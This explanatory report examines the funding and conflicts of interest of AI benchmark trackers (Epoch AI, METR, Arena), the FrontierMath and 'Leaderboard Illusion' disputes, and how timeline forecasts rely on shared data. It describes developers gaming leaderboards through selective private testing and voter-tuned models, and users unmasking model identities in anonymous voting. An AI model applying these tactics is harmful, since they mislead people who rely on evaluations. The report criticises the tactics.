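| Arena | High: customers include OpenAI, Google and xAI | Some: developers receive data from votes | High for unreleased models | Some: private models' scores stay unpublished | Unclear |

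Developers' own usage reports would score high in every column.

### Where the money comes from

Epoch AI gives the most detail about its funding, listing donations of $70,000 or more in *Funders*. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave about $47.8 million between June 2022 and October 2026, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Its total is 96% of the value of all listed donations with a stated amount.

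Epoch AI does paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, as well as for governments and investment firms. It doesn't publish the fees, but reports that most of its funding comes from grants and donations. It invests part of its money in chip and AI stocks, so it gains financially if the industry it measures does well.

Google DeepMind paid for the paper behind the ECI, and some of its safety researchers helped write it. Epoch AI has full rights to the index and publishes the code, so outsiders can check whether the calculation favours Google's models. Checking whether the choice of benchmarks favours them takes more judgement.

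METR names many donors, including the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, Longview Philanthropy and the UK AI Security Institute, but gives no amounts, so outsiders can't tell whether one donor dominates, as one does at Epoch AI. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, though it uses "significant free tokens" from them.

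METR's rules on donations have become stricter. Barnes wrote in an earlier post, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI developers if they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

The Stanford AI Index shows its sponsors only as logos. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026) identifies them as Google, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy, the US National Science Foundation, Quid and the technology company Infosys. Quid also supplies the Index's investment figures. Stanford HAI discloses that Jack Clark of Anthropic and James Manyika of Google sit on the Index's steering committee.

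Arena has the closest commercial ties to developers. Roof and Drew report in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* that the company, then called LMArena, raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion to help it evaluate models for customers such as OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft. The investors include Felicis, the University of California and Andreessen Horowitz. Customers pay based on usage, according to the research firm Sacra, so Arena earns more when developers test more models.

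Artificial Analysis lists its backers but doesn't disclose how much they invested. The backers include Nat Friedman, Andrew Ng and Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face. The company sells market intelligence, advice and custom benchmarking.

### The FrontierMath case

In 2024 Epoch AI needed money for a mathematics benchmark hard enough to test frontier models. Friedman had paid for a pilot. Epoch AI approached several possible funders, and OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, which it owns. Epoch AI doesn't state the price, but a commenter on LessWrong estimated from job advertisements that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million. The top of that range is about half of the $4.1 million that Coefficient Giving donated in April 2024.

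More than 60 mathematicians contributed and signed confidentiality agreements. Epoch AI told them not to email each other about the problems or use online editors, to prevent leaks. Many didn't know that an AI developer was paying for the work.

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI, because the contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose its role. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its model o3, which it said scored about 25% on FrontierMath. Epoch AI then thanked OpenAI for its support in a new version of its paper. In January 2025, the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew wide attention to the arrangement and raised the question of what OpenAI could see.

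Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions Epoch AI would keep to itself. Epoch AI was still finishing that set when OpenAI announced o3's score, so nobody could yet test the model on FrontierMath problems whose solutions OpenAI hadn't seen.

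Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied in the LessWrong discussion that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. A contributor doubted that even a written promise would help, since outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI kept it. Other commenters argued that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems. A developer can run many small experimental models on a hard benchmark and keep the training methods that raise the score, which is far more useful than a single test of the finished model. OpenAI denied using the problems to guide the development of o3.

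Some critics also thought mathematicians had joined to help warn the public about dangerous capabilities, but had instead helped a developer create them. One commenter disagreed, guessing that informing the world did more good than any acceleration did harm, but still thought Epoch AI had made a mistake.

Besiroglu apologised and wrote that Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the source of the funding. The later clarification states that the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, without naming it. Epoch AI had told some contributors but not others, so the contract explains only part of the secrecy.

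Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, promised in *What is Epoch?* (2025) to tell all future contributors who was funding the work and to name each benchmark's funders by the time it was released. He also promised that Epoch AI would keep ownership of future benchmarks and offer AI companies equal access to them. These promises came too late to apply to FrontierMath Tier 4, which OpenAI also commissioned. Sevilla acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in its models' scores.

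The holdout sets help but are small. Suppose a model can solve 25% of problems like those in FrontierMath. Its scores on the 250 problems with shared solutions and the 50 held back could differ by 13 percentage points by chance alone. A smaller advantage from having seen the solutions would be hard to detect.

Very high scores are easier to interpret. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*, 20 of Tier 4's 50 problems form a private holdout set, so a model that had only memorised solutions to the other 30 would score at most 60%. If the revised version kept a similar share of problems private, memorisation can't explain GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6%.

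### "The Leaderboard Illusion" and Arena's reply

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 2 million Arena votes and 243 models, and found that Meta had tested 27 private models on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Arena didn't require developers to publish the scores of all the models they tested, so a developer could test many versions and release the one that did best.

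The paper also found that developers received very different amounts of data, with Google and OpenAI each getting about a fifth of the total. Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without announcing it, while its official list of retired models had 47 entries. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of their models unusually rarely. They disclosed this, and most of their claims rest on data that Arena could check.

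LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer could test private models and that its policy had been public since March 2024. It had helped Cohere test nine models before release in 2025. It also disputed the claim, based on a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores, that private testing could add 100 points to a score. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. An 11-point lead means winning 51.6% of votes. LMArena added that this advantage disappears as people vote on the released model.

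That argument works if the private versions are equally good and one scores higher by luck. If they differ, the developer will choose the version that voters like most, and new votes won't remove its advantage. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. But a model can win votes through its style without being more capable. According to a statement from Arena quoted by Willison (2025), Meta entered a version of Llama 4 customised to appeal to human voters and didn't make this clear. Arena then added the publicly downloadable version and tightened its rules.

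Singh and colleagues tested how much a developer could gain from training on Arena data. Raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show how human voters would respond. The objection is fair, and the experiment doesn't establish how large the gain on Arena itself would be.

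Another dispute is mostly about definitions. Arena reported that open models made up 40.9% of its leaderboard data and accused the paper of putting the share at 8.8%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. The paper attributes another 29.7% to models with downloadable weights, for a total of 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Arena promised to mark retired models clearly. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena would label the score "provisional" until the released model had 2,000 new votes. It didn't agree to publish every private score, which was the paper's first recommendation. The programmer Simon Willison had found Arena's earlier reply on social media disappointing for the same reason, since he thought unpublished scores encourage developers to game the ranking and hide how often their models do badly.

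### Does developers' money make trackers lenient?

If a sponsor's funding biased a tracker, we would expect the sponsor's models to do better on it than on comparable tests elsewhere, or the tracker to soften or leave out findings that embarrass the sponsor.

The published scores show little sign of bias toward funders. Google DeepMind funded the work behind the ECI, but Anthropic holds the current record on it. OpenAI and Google sponsor the AI Index, but it names both among the companies that no longer disclose basic facts about their largest models. The most doubtful FrontierMath score is the 25% from OpenAI's own test of o3. Epoch AI's data later showed the same score for GPT-5, a stronger model. OpenAI may have let o3 reason for longer or used different problems, but a sponsor's own result needs an independent check.

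There is better evidence that access influences what trackers publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies couldn't veto the report, although some earlier agreements had allowed this. But METR admits that wanting to maintain good relationships with them affected its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

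Each company could also withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information, so one that expected an embarrassing result could have left without readers knowing. METR stands by its conclusions, and the redactions may have mattered little. For its report on GPT-5, METR's Sato listed what METR had removed, such as longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and wrote that this hadn't changed the conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, as they do with Anthropic's later redactions.

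### Do worried donors make trackers alarmist?

Several of METR's donors support work on catastrophic risks from AI, and METR also warns that humanity could lose control of advanced systems. If METR were alarmist, its errors would mostly exaggerate AI capabilities, or it would regularly hide results that make AI look weak.

METR has published results that make AI look less capable. In a randomised trial, it found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced software developers down, although they believed the tools helped. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that newer tools do seem to speed developers up, and that the trial probably underestimates the gain because some people refused to work without AI. METR also published Barry's analysis, which suggested that its 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was too high. It would have had little reason to do that if it were trying to frighten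 people. The known errors also don't all exaggerate AI's abilities, since METR's treatment of failed human attempts makes time horizons too short.

High capability scores suit both AI developers, who can advertise a long time horizon, and philanthropists worried about AI, who can cite it as a warning. Replacing developers' money with donations from these philanthropists therefore wouldn't remove the pressure to exaggerate capabilities. Their interests conflict mainly in assessments of risk, where developers would prefer reassuring conclusions.

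Donors' concerns probably have more effect on what trackers study than on the numbers they report. METR chooses evaluations partly for their relevance to loss of control, so it publishes more about autonomous software work than about, say, nursing. Coefficient Giving's $2.7 million grant for a public data-centre tracker gave Epoch AI a reason to expand that dataset.

Staff also move between organisations with similar concerns. METR's team now includes Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, who had both used its chart in their forecasts, and Jean-Stanislas Denain, formerly of Epoch AI. Barnes, who founded METR, signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left OpenAI and later sold her OpenAI shares to reduce conflicts of interest. Among Epoch AI's former staff, Marius Hobbhahn left to start Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, while Besiroglu and three colleagues founded Mechanize, which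 creates data for automating work.

### Remedies in use

Open data and code let critics check a tracker without trusting its funders. Independent statisticians could reanalyse METR's time horizons because METR had released much of the data, though some checks still require information it keeps private. The AI Index offers its public data for download, and Arena released more than 2,000 votes during the Llama 4 dispute.

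Tests can't be fully open, because developers could train on them. Keeping questions private prevents this, but then outsiders can't check them for mistakes. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the risks of relying on evaluators who hide part of their process. It also points out that users can undermine Arena's anonymous voting by asking a model to reveal its identity before it answers. FrontierMath publishes a few sample problems and keeps the rest private, so readers can see what the questions are like but can't check the whole benchmark for errors.

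Disclosure is now more common. METR labels each of its model evaluations "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Our World in Data, which republishes FrontierMath scores, mentions OpenAI's funding in its description of the benchmark. But some information remains private. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, which cover its funding and relationships with developers as well as unreleased models.

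Outside evaluators are also trying to agree on common standards. METR helped launch the AI Evaluator Forum and wants clearer rules on what developers must show evaluators and the public. Such rules could stop a developer from choosing the least demanding evaluator, but only if most evaluators follow them.

Public money is an alternative to funding from AI developers and private donors. The UK AI Security Institute runs its own tests and supports METR, and the National Science Foundation supports the AI Index. Governments have interests too, such as promoting their own AI industries. Epoch AI lists governments only as clients, which pay for particular projects, and almost all of its listed donations come from Coefficient Giving.

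## How timeline forecasts depend on a few datasets

An error in a tracker's data carries over to every forecast that uses the data. Many well-known forecasts of when AI will automate AI research draw on METR's time horizons, Epoch AI's figures or both, so they can all be wrong for the same reason. The effect on each forecast depends on which inputs come from the trackers and which the forecaster has to guess.

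### Inside the AI Futures Project's model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced the current version of the mathematical model that the AI Futures Project uses for its forecasts. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI developer would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model projects when effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, will reach the level that an Automated Coder requires.

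Nobody can observe in advance how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require, so the project's forecasters originally estimated it from METR's chart. They chose the time horizon they thought an Automated Coder would need, then extended METR's trend to find how much effective compute would produce that horizon.

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project switched to version 1.1 of METR's tasks and added results for three new models. Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, largely because of these data. He also cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one, but this was a judgement he made because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

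A plain extrapolation shows roughly how much each change matters. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% time horizon of about one hour, and a working year has about 2,000 hours. Getting from one hour to three working years takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate and 50 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year saves another six months, for a total of 25. Kokotajlo's median moved by less than that, from late 2029 to mid-2028, because his model, unlike this extrapolation, allows for doublings getting faster and AI speeding up research.

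The assumption about faster doublings is the weak point. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa warns that changing the one parameter that controls this assumption could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

By August, the forecasters themselves thought the method had "huge weaknesses". They didn't know what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. The AI Futures Project therefore added two other ways to estimate the required effective compute. Its favourite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a developer's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no gain, so the forecasters assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If uplift is $u$ today, has to reach $U$, and $u-1$ doubles every $d$ months, then

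$$\text{months to wait} = d \times \log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

Kokotajlo's estimates were $u = 2$, $U = 20$ and $d = 5$. They give a wait of 21 months, until May 2028.

His value of 2 for today's uplift was a compromise between very different sources. METR's developer study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low, while Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4, which is probably too high. The Automated Coder arrives in spring 2030 if the formula uses 1.04 and in September 2027 if it uses 4.

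The doubling time is also uncertain. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. But the first figure was a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the second was a geometric mean, so the two surveys aren't directly comparable. The forecasters lengthened the estimate to 3.5 months because the later model, Claude Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's usual trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

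The remaining method uses revenue, which the forecasters treat as an exponential function of the ECI. They have to guess how much the leading developer will be earning when it gets an Automated Coder. All three methods use figures from METR or Epoch AI, but to produce a date, each also requires a guess about what level of its measure corresponds to an Automated Coder.

Forecasters can reach very different dates from the same model and trackers, as three did in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The median date for an Automated Coder was November 2027 for Daniel Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. They were 90% confident of having one by 2030, 2050 and 2070, respectively.

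### The update of 10 November 2026

Less than three months later, the forecasters largely agreed. Lifland and colleagues wrote that each of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast, had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI that could automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

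The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. If the company is progressing twice as fast as before, and would be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, then AI multiplies its pace by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. In August, Kokotajlo had forecast less than a 4% chance of a factor that high by November.

Lifland and colleagues estimated the new date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
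|---|---|
| Extending recent progress in "research taste", the skill of choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extending self-reported gains in researchers' output | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which assumes that better software alone can sustain an explosion in capability | During 2027 |
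| The full model, keeping only simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The full model's result depends most directly on METR's estimate of a 1.7 speed-up. The forecasters did not change the model's parameters, but discarded the simulations that didn't match that estimate. Kokotajlo's version had given so little probability to a speed-up of 1.7 or more that the remaining simulations come from its extreme tail. If METR's estimate is wrong, the result is based on the wrong simulations.

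It could easily be wrong. If AI still accounts for 80% of the acceleration, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total implies AI-driven speed-ups of about 1.2 to 2.1. In one version of their calculation, the forecasters assume that the speed-up was already 1.2 in May. If the true value in November was also 1.2, AI's contribution had hardly grown in six months, and the case for moving the date so far would be much weaker.

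The other methods provide some support, but much of their data also comes from Anthropic. The forecasters published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They acknowledged that the modelling might contain errors, but doubted that these would undermine their main conclusions.

Zvi Mowshowitz read the same assessment and changed his mind less. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He agrees with the direction of the updates, but thinks people should have made many of them months earlier, when OpenAI and Anthropic described their internal progress. He also worries that some forecasters now treat a possibility as the default.

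### Forecasts built in other ways

Kwa's model for METR has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's, and doesn't use time horizons at all. He thinks they are too poorly defined for the purpose, although he helped invent them. His model predicts the share $f$ of AI research tasks that AI can do, using the same S-shaped curve as the ECI:

$$f = \sigma\big(v \times (\ln E - \ln E_{50})\big)$$

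Here $E$ is effective compute, $E_{50}$ is the level at which AI can do half of the tasks, and $v$ determines how quickly automation increases as $E$ grows. Kwa assumes that $f$ was between 25% and 50% in January 2026. He also assumes that effective compute initially grows 13-fold a year, which comes from multiplying 2.6-fold growth in computing power by a fivefold gain from better software. The 2.6 figure agrees with Epoch AI's estimates. The other inputs are "basically educated guesses", taken from other timeline models and from asking around.

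The forecast depends most on the guess for $v$, which determines how much more effective compute it takes to raise the share of tasks. Kwa assumes that going from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much. At the middle of his ranges, going from 38% to 99% takes two million times as much. If effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year, that would take 5.7 years, until autumn 2031. With the extreme values for $v$, the date would be the start of 2029 or spring 2034. The growth rate of computing power, the tracked input, has much less influence. If it were twofold a year instead of 2.6-fold, the central date would be only eight months later.

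Kwa's simulations let the growth rates change over time and give a median of 2032 for 99% automation. He puts little weight on the exact year, since he spent only about 15 hours on the project. But he suspects that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* uses scaling laws to estimate how much training compute transformative AI would need, then projects spending, hardware and algorithms to find when a developer could afford it. With its default settings, which are calibrated on past trends, the model gives a high chance of transformative AI by the 2050s. Errors in Epoch AI's compute estimates could affect this result, but errors in METR's time horizons could not, because the model doesn't use METR's tasks.

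Forecasting panels rely on their members' judgement rather than a formula. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects new predictions every month from AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and successful forecasters. In one survey covered in LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, panellists predicted both when artificial general intelligence would arrive and how METR's time horizons would grow. They may well have used the time-horizon trend to predict when artificial general intelligence would arrive.

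Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes, also asks individuals to judge when an AI will be much better than the best human at every cognitive task. In an earlier round, their medians ranged from 2028 to 2050, with 2031 in the middle, and at least one forecaster's 90% range extended to "never". The group has since moved its date to about 2028, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026). That article appeared two weeks after METR's assessment of Anthropic, which suggests that the assessment influenced the change, but nobody can calculate by how much because the forecasters use judgement rather than a formula.

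| Forecast | Result | METR data | Epoch AI data | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder: medians from November 2027 to January 2030 | Time horizons, developer study | ECI | Anthropic surveys, revenue, judgement |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher during 2027 | Assessment of Anthropic | ECI | Anthropic's automation figures, judgement |
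| METR's simpler model | 99% automation of AI research in 2032 | None | Growth in computing power | Guesses, partly from other models |
| Epoch AI's compute model | High chance of transformative AI by the 2050s | None | Compute, hardware, algorithms, spending | Scaling laws |
| LEAP | Monthly predictions on many questions | Time horizons | FrontierMath scores | Panellists' judgement |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI in about 2028 | Not stated | Not stated | Forecasters' judgement |

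The dates in the table refer to different events, so the later ones don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones.

### How far an error moves the date

An error in the level of time horizons has a limited effect on forecast dates. If time horizons double every 3.6 months (tenfold growth a year), an error in the human completion times that shifted every time horizon by a factor of 2.3 would move a forecast date by 1.2 doublings, or about four months.

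An error in the growth rate matters more, and its effect increases with the distance to the target. The table starts from 16 hours, the longest time horizon METR could measure reliably before it added longer tasks:

| Target | Doublings from 16 hours | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 25 months | 49 months |

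Both doubling times have a basis in METR's data, so choosing between them means deciding how many past years still resemble the future.

The choice of target matters about as much. At the faster rate, setting the target at a working year instead of a working month adds 13 months to the forecast, and no dataset can show which target is right.

In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated when models would be able to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. GPT-5's 80% time horizon was 25 minutes, so the target was 8.6 doublings away. Assuming a doubling time of 170 days, he calculated that models would reach it in four years. A four-month doubling time would shorten this to a little under three years. Greenblatt wasn't confident about extending the trend so far, because compute growth might slow or progress might accelerate.

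A steady doubling time is an assumption. If every doubling takes four months, models go from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year in 28 months. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, they get there in 21 months, and if each takes 10% longer, they need 38. A change that small would be hard to detect in noisy data over a few doublings, but it moves the forecast date by up to ten months.

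### When several forecasts agree

If several people measure a table and get nearly the same length, we trust the result more than any single measurement, because they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake. Forecasters sometimes reason the same way. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, coding uplift and revenue all gave him similar dates for an Automated Coder. He had guessed the parameters without first working out the results, and he took the agreement as some reason to be more confident.

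This argument requires the errors to be independent, which is doubtful for several reasons. All three methods estimate only how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The same model then projects when developers will reach that amount, so if it overestimates growth, all three dates will be too early. The uplift and revenue calculations also both use the ECI. The same person chose the parameters for every method, and the project acknowledges that subconscious bias could have influenced these choices and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before setting his own parameters.

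Statisticians can express the loss as an effective number of forecasts. Suppose $n$ forecasts are equally uncertain and the errors of any two have a correlation of $r$. Their average is then only as precise as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent forecasts. With $r = 0$, five forecasts count as five. With $r = 0.8$, they count as 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$, which is 1.25 in this case. If each forecast has a typical error of 24 months, averaging five independent ones reduces it to 11 months, but averaging five with a correlation of 0.8 reduces it only to 22.

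The value of 0.8 is illustrative. Nobody has measured the correlation between timeline forecasts, because that would take many forecasts with known outcomes, and the milestones haven't happened yet. Predictions about nearer events give some evidence about how correlated forecasters' errors are. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these predictions and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred. Most LEAP forecasts expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the total was already $100 billion in July. Averaging these groups' forecasts wouldn't have helped much, because they were mostly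 wrong in the same direction. The main exception was the leaders of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic.

Todd's results cover one unusually fast period, so they can't establish how correlated forecasts are in general. But his explanation of his own errors points to a shared cause. In early 2025, anyone who looked at the same charts had to make a forecast without knowing whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. Todd often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends.

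The trackers also overlap. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. These three results are not fully independent, because the measures largely cover the same models and the ECI also includes mathematics benchmarks.

Some forecasters also weigh other evidence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project had published in 2025. They first found that measurable progress was running at 65% of the scenario's pace, then raised this to about 75%, a pace that would put an Automated Coder in mid-2027. Lifland and Halstead also used a test of research taste by another organisation, P-Zero Research, to set their August parameters. Greenblatt's evidence included very large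 programming projects that AI had completed. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

This reply is partly right. The P-Zero test and Greenblatt's examples don't depend on METR's tasks or completion times. The comparison with the scenario is less independent, because it grades quantities that the AI Futures Project's model also uses, such as compute and research speed-up. The forecasters also influence one another. Kokotajlo adjusts his estimates towards those of Lifland and Greenblatt. Kwa simplified the AI Futures Project's model and took some of his guesses from other forecasts. If the extra evidence lowered the correlation between five forecasts from 0.8 to 0.5, they would count as 1.7 independent forecasts instead of 1.2.

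When the effective number of independent forecasts is low, a reader who has seen one of them learns little from finding that four others agree. The forecasts could still be right, since one accurate dataset that everybody uses is better than five poor ones.

### Cotra's January forecast as a test

In January, Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026. Her forecast is a useful test because she also gave a range, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Reaching her median from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of almost five hours required a doubling about every five months for the rest of the year.

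By March, Planned Obsolescence had called her software forecasts "much too conservative". If the time horizon doubled every five months from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it would reach 48 hours by December, above the top of her range. Doubling every four months would bring it to 68 hours, and even the old seven-month rate would bring it to 32. Her median would be right only if METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was much too high or growth slowed sharply.

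Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally because it was so uncertain, and she also looked at individual tasks. Of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had completed 14 at least once and four reliably. Outside METR's tests, AI agents had written an imperfect web browser and an imperfect compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. A person would have needed weeks or months for such projects. This evidence supported her new guess of more than 100 hours, but it was weaker for ordinary software work because the browser and compiler had unusually precise specifications.

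METR's chart saturated before it could be used to check Cotra's forecast, but her other forecasts are easier to check. The top ECI score has already passed her forecast for December. In July, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was within $10 billion of her forecast for those two companies plus xAI.

Different organisations produce the figures for time horizons, benchmark scores and revenue, so a flaw in METR's tasks can't explain why all three of her forecasts looked too low. AI advanced faster than the trends she had extended. Forecasts built on separate datasets can therefore all be wrong at once, because they all depend on how fast AI advances.

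## How widely shared trend charts affect public beliefs

People other than forecasters also extend METR's time horizon chart into the future. During 2025 and 2026, the chart spread from a research paper to newspapers and investors. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler told LessWrong readers that they had all seen it.

### How the chart spread

The paper that introduced the chart in March 2025 was about software tasks, but people who shared the chart online often left this out. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus observed in *The latest AI scaling graph* that posts on social media made claims about tasks in general, which the paper never did. None of the posts he had seen mentioned that progress on software might not carry over to other kinds of thinking.

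Some enthusiasts were more careful. Todd called the chart the most important graph in AI, but explained that most valuable work doesn't consist of well-defined, hour-long tasks. This was why AI hadn't yet automated much office work, though he thought the chart suggested that was about to change.

Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a Sky News report, appeared on 25 February, five days after METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its time horizon chart. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a New York Times article, followed in April. It reports that Wall Street investors study the chart obsessively and that AI companies compete for the longest time horizon. It also suggests that people who credit the chart with holding up the global stock market may be exaggerating only slightly. METR had about 30 staff at the time.

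The chart's use by governments is harder to trace. foxphilip, who wrote an explainer for policymakers, describes the chart as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of research on AI capabilities and risks. He recommends it to any official who has time for only one indicator.

Journalists also tried to correct how people read the chart. MIT Technology Review called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI", and Sydney Von Arx of METR told the magazine that people were reading too much into the graph. *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* (Thompson, 2026) quoted her and added that a measure that becomes a meme "gains in popularity what it forfeits in precision". MIT Technology Review covered the misreadings again on 20 November, when METR published its update. According to Newsroom America, the magazine blamed the frequent misreadings on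 the complexity of METR's measures.

### Common misreadings

Even specialists simplify the chart. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes a model's time horizon as the longest task it can complete, but METR's curves predict some successes on tasks well beyond that horizon. Several of the examples below come from articles that correctly explain other limitations of the chart.

| Misreading | Example | Correct reading |
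|---|---|---|
| It shows how long a model can run unaided | The Star: how long agents "could work before getting stuck" | It shows how long the task takes a person; models are usually several times faster |
| Models complete tasks of this length reliably | The Star: the length of task an agent could complete "reliably" | METR predicts success half the time |
| It covers all work | Social media posts that Marcus read | It covers mainly software, machine learning and cyber security; METR found time horizons 40–100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen |
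| The central estimate is exact | Thompson: "more than 14 hours" for Claude Opus 4.6 | METR's corrected estimate is about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 |
| A doubling means AI is twice as good | Coast FM: "twice as good" about every seven months | The length of the tasks doubles, which needn't double a model's usefulness |

The 14-hour figure was also out of date. METR announced it in February and corrected it on 3 March, two weeks before Thompson's article. Similarly, analysts were still using OpenAI's 2018 compute trend four years later.

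How much the 50% success rate matters depends on how the model is used. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues that a model that succeeds half the time can be very valuable to people who check every result, because they can throw away the failures. A company that sends a model's output straight to customers needs a success rate of somewhere between 95% and 99.9%.

For a related reason, doubling a model's time horizon does not mean it is "twice as good". METR explains that the model might need human help half as often, but its failures would probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. The human work saved could therefore grow much more slowly than the time horizon.

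Sky News also made a mistake in the other direction, by warning that AI progress "could just as easily be slowing down". *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about three hours, from a later version of the chart than the one that gave 2 hours 17 minutes. If time horizons had kept doubling every seven months after GPT-5's release in August 2025, the best model would have reached about 5.4 hours by February 2026. The lower end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 6 hours at the time. GPT-5's figure is uncertain too, but the data made a speed-up much more likely than a slowdown.

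### The same data on different axes

Lee lists time horizons for five models. On a chart 120 millimetres tall, with the logarithmic axis starting at 30 seconds, their points would be at these heights:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Linear axis | Logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds | 0.1 mm | 0 mm |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 0.7 mm | 34 mm |
| o1 | 40 minutes | 7 mm | 72 mm |
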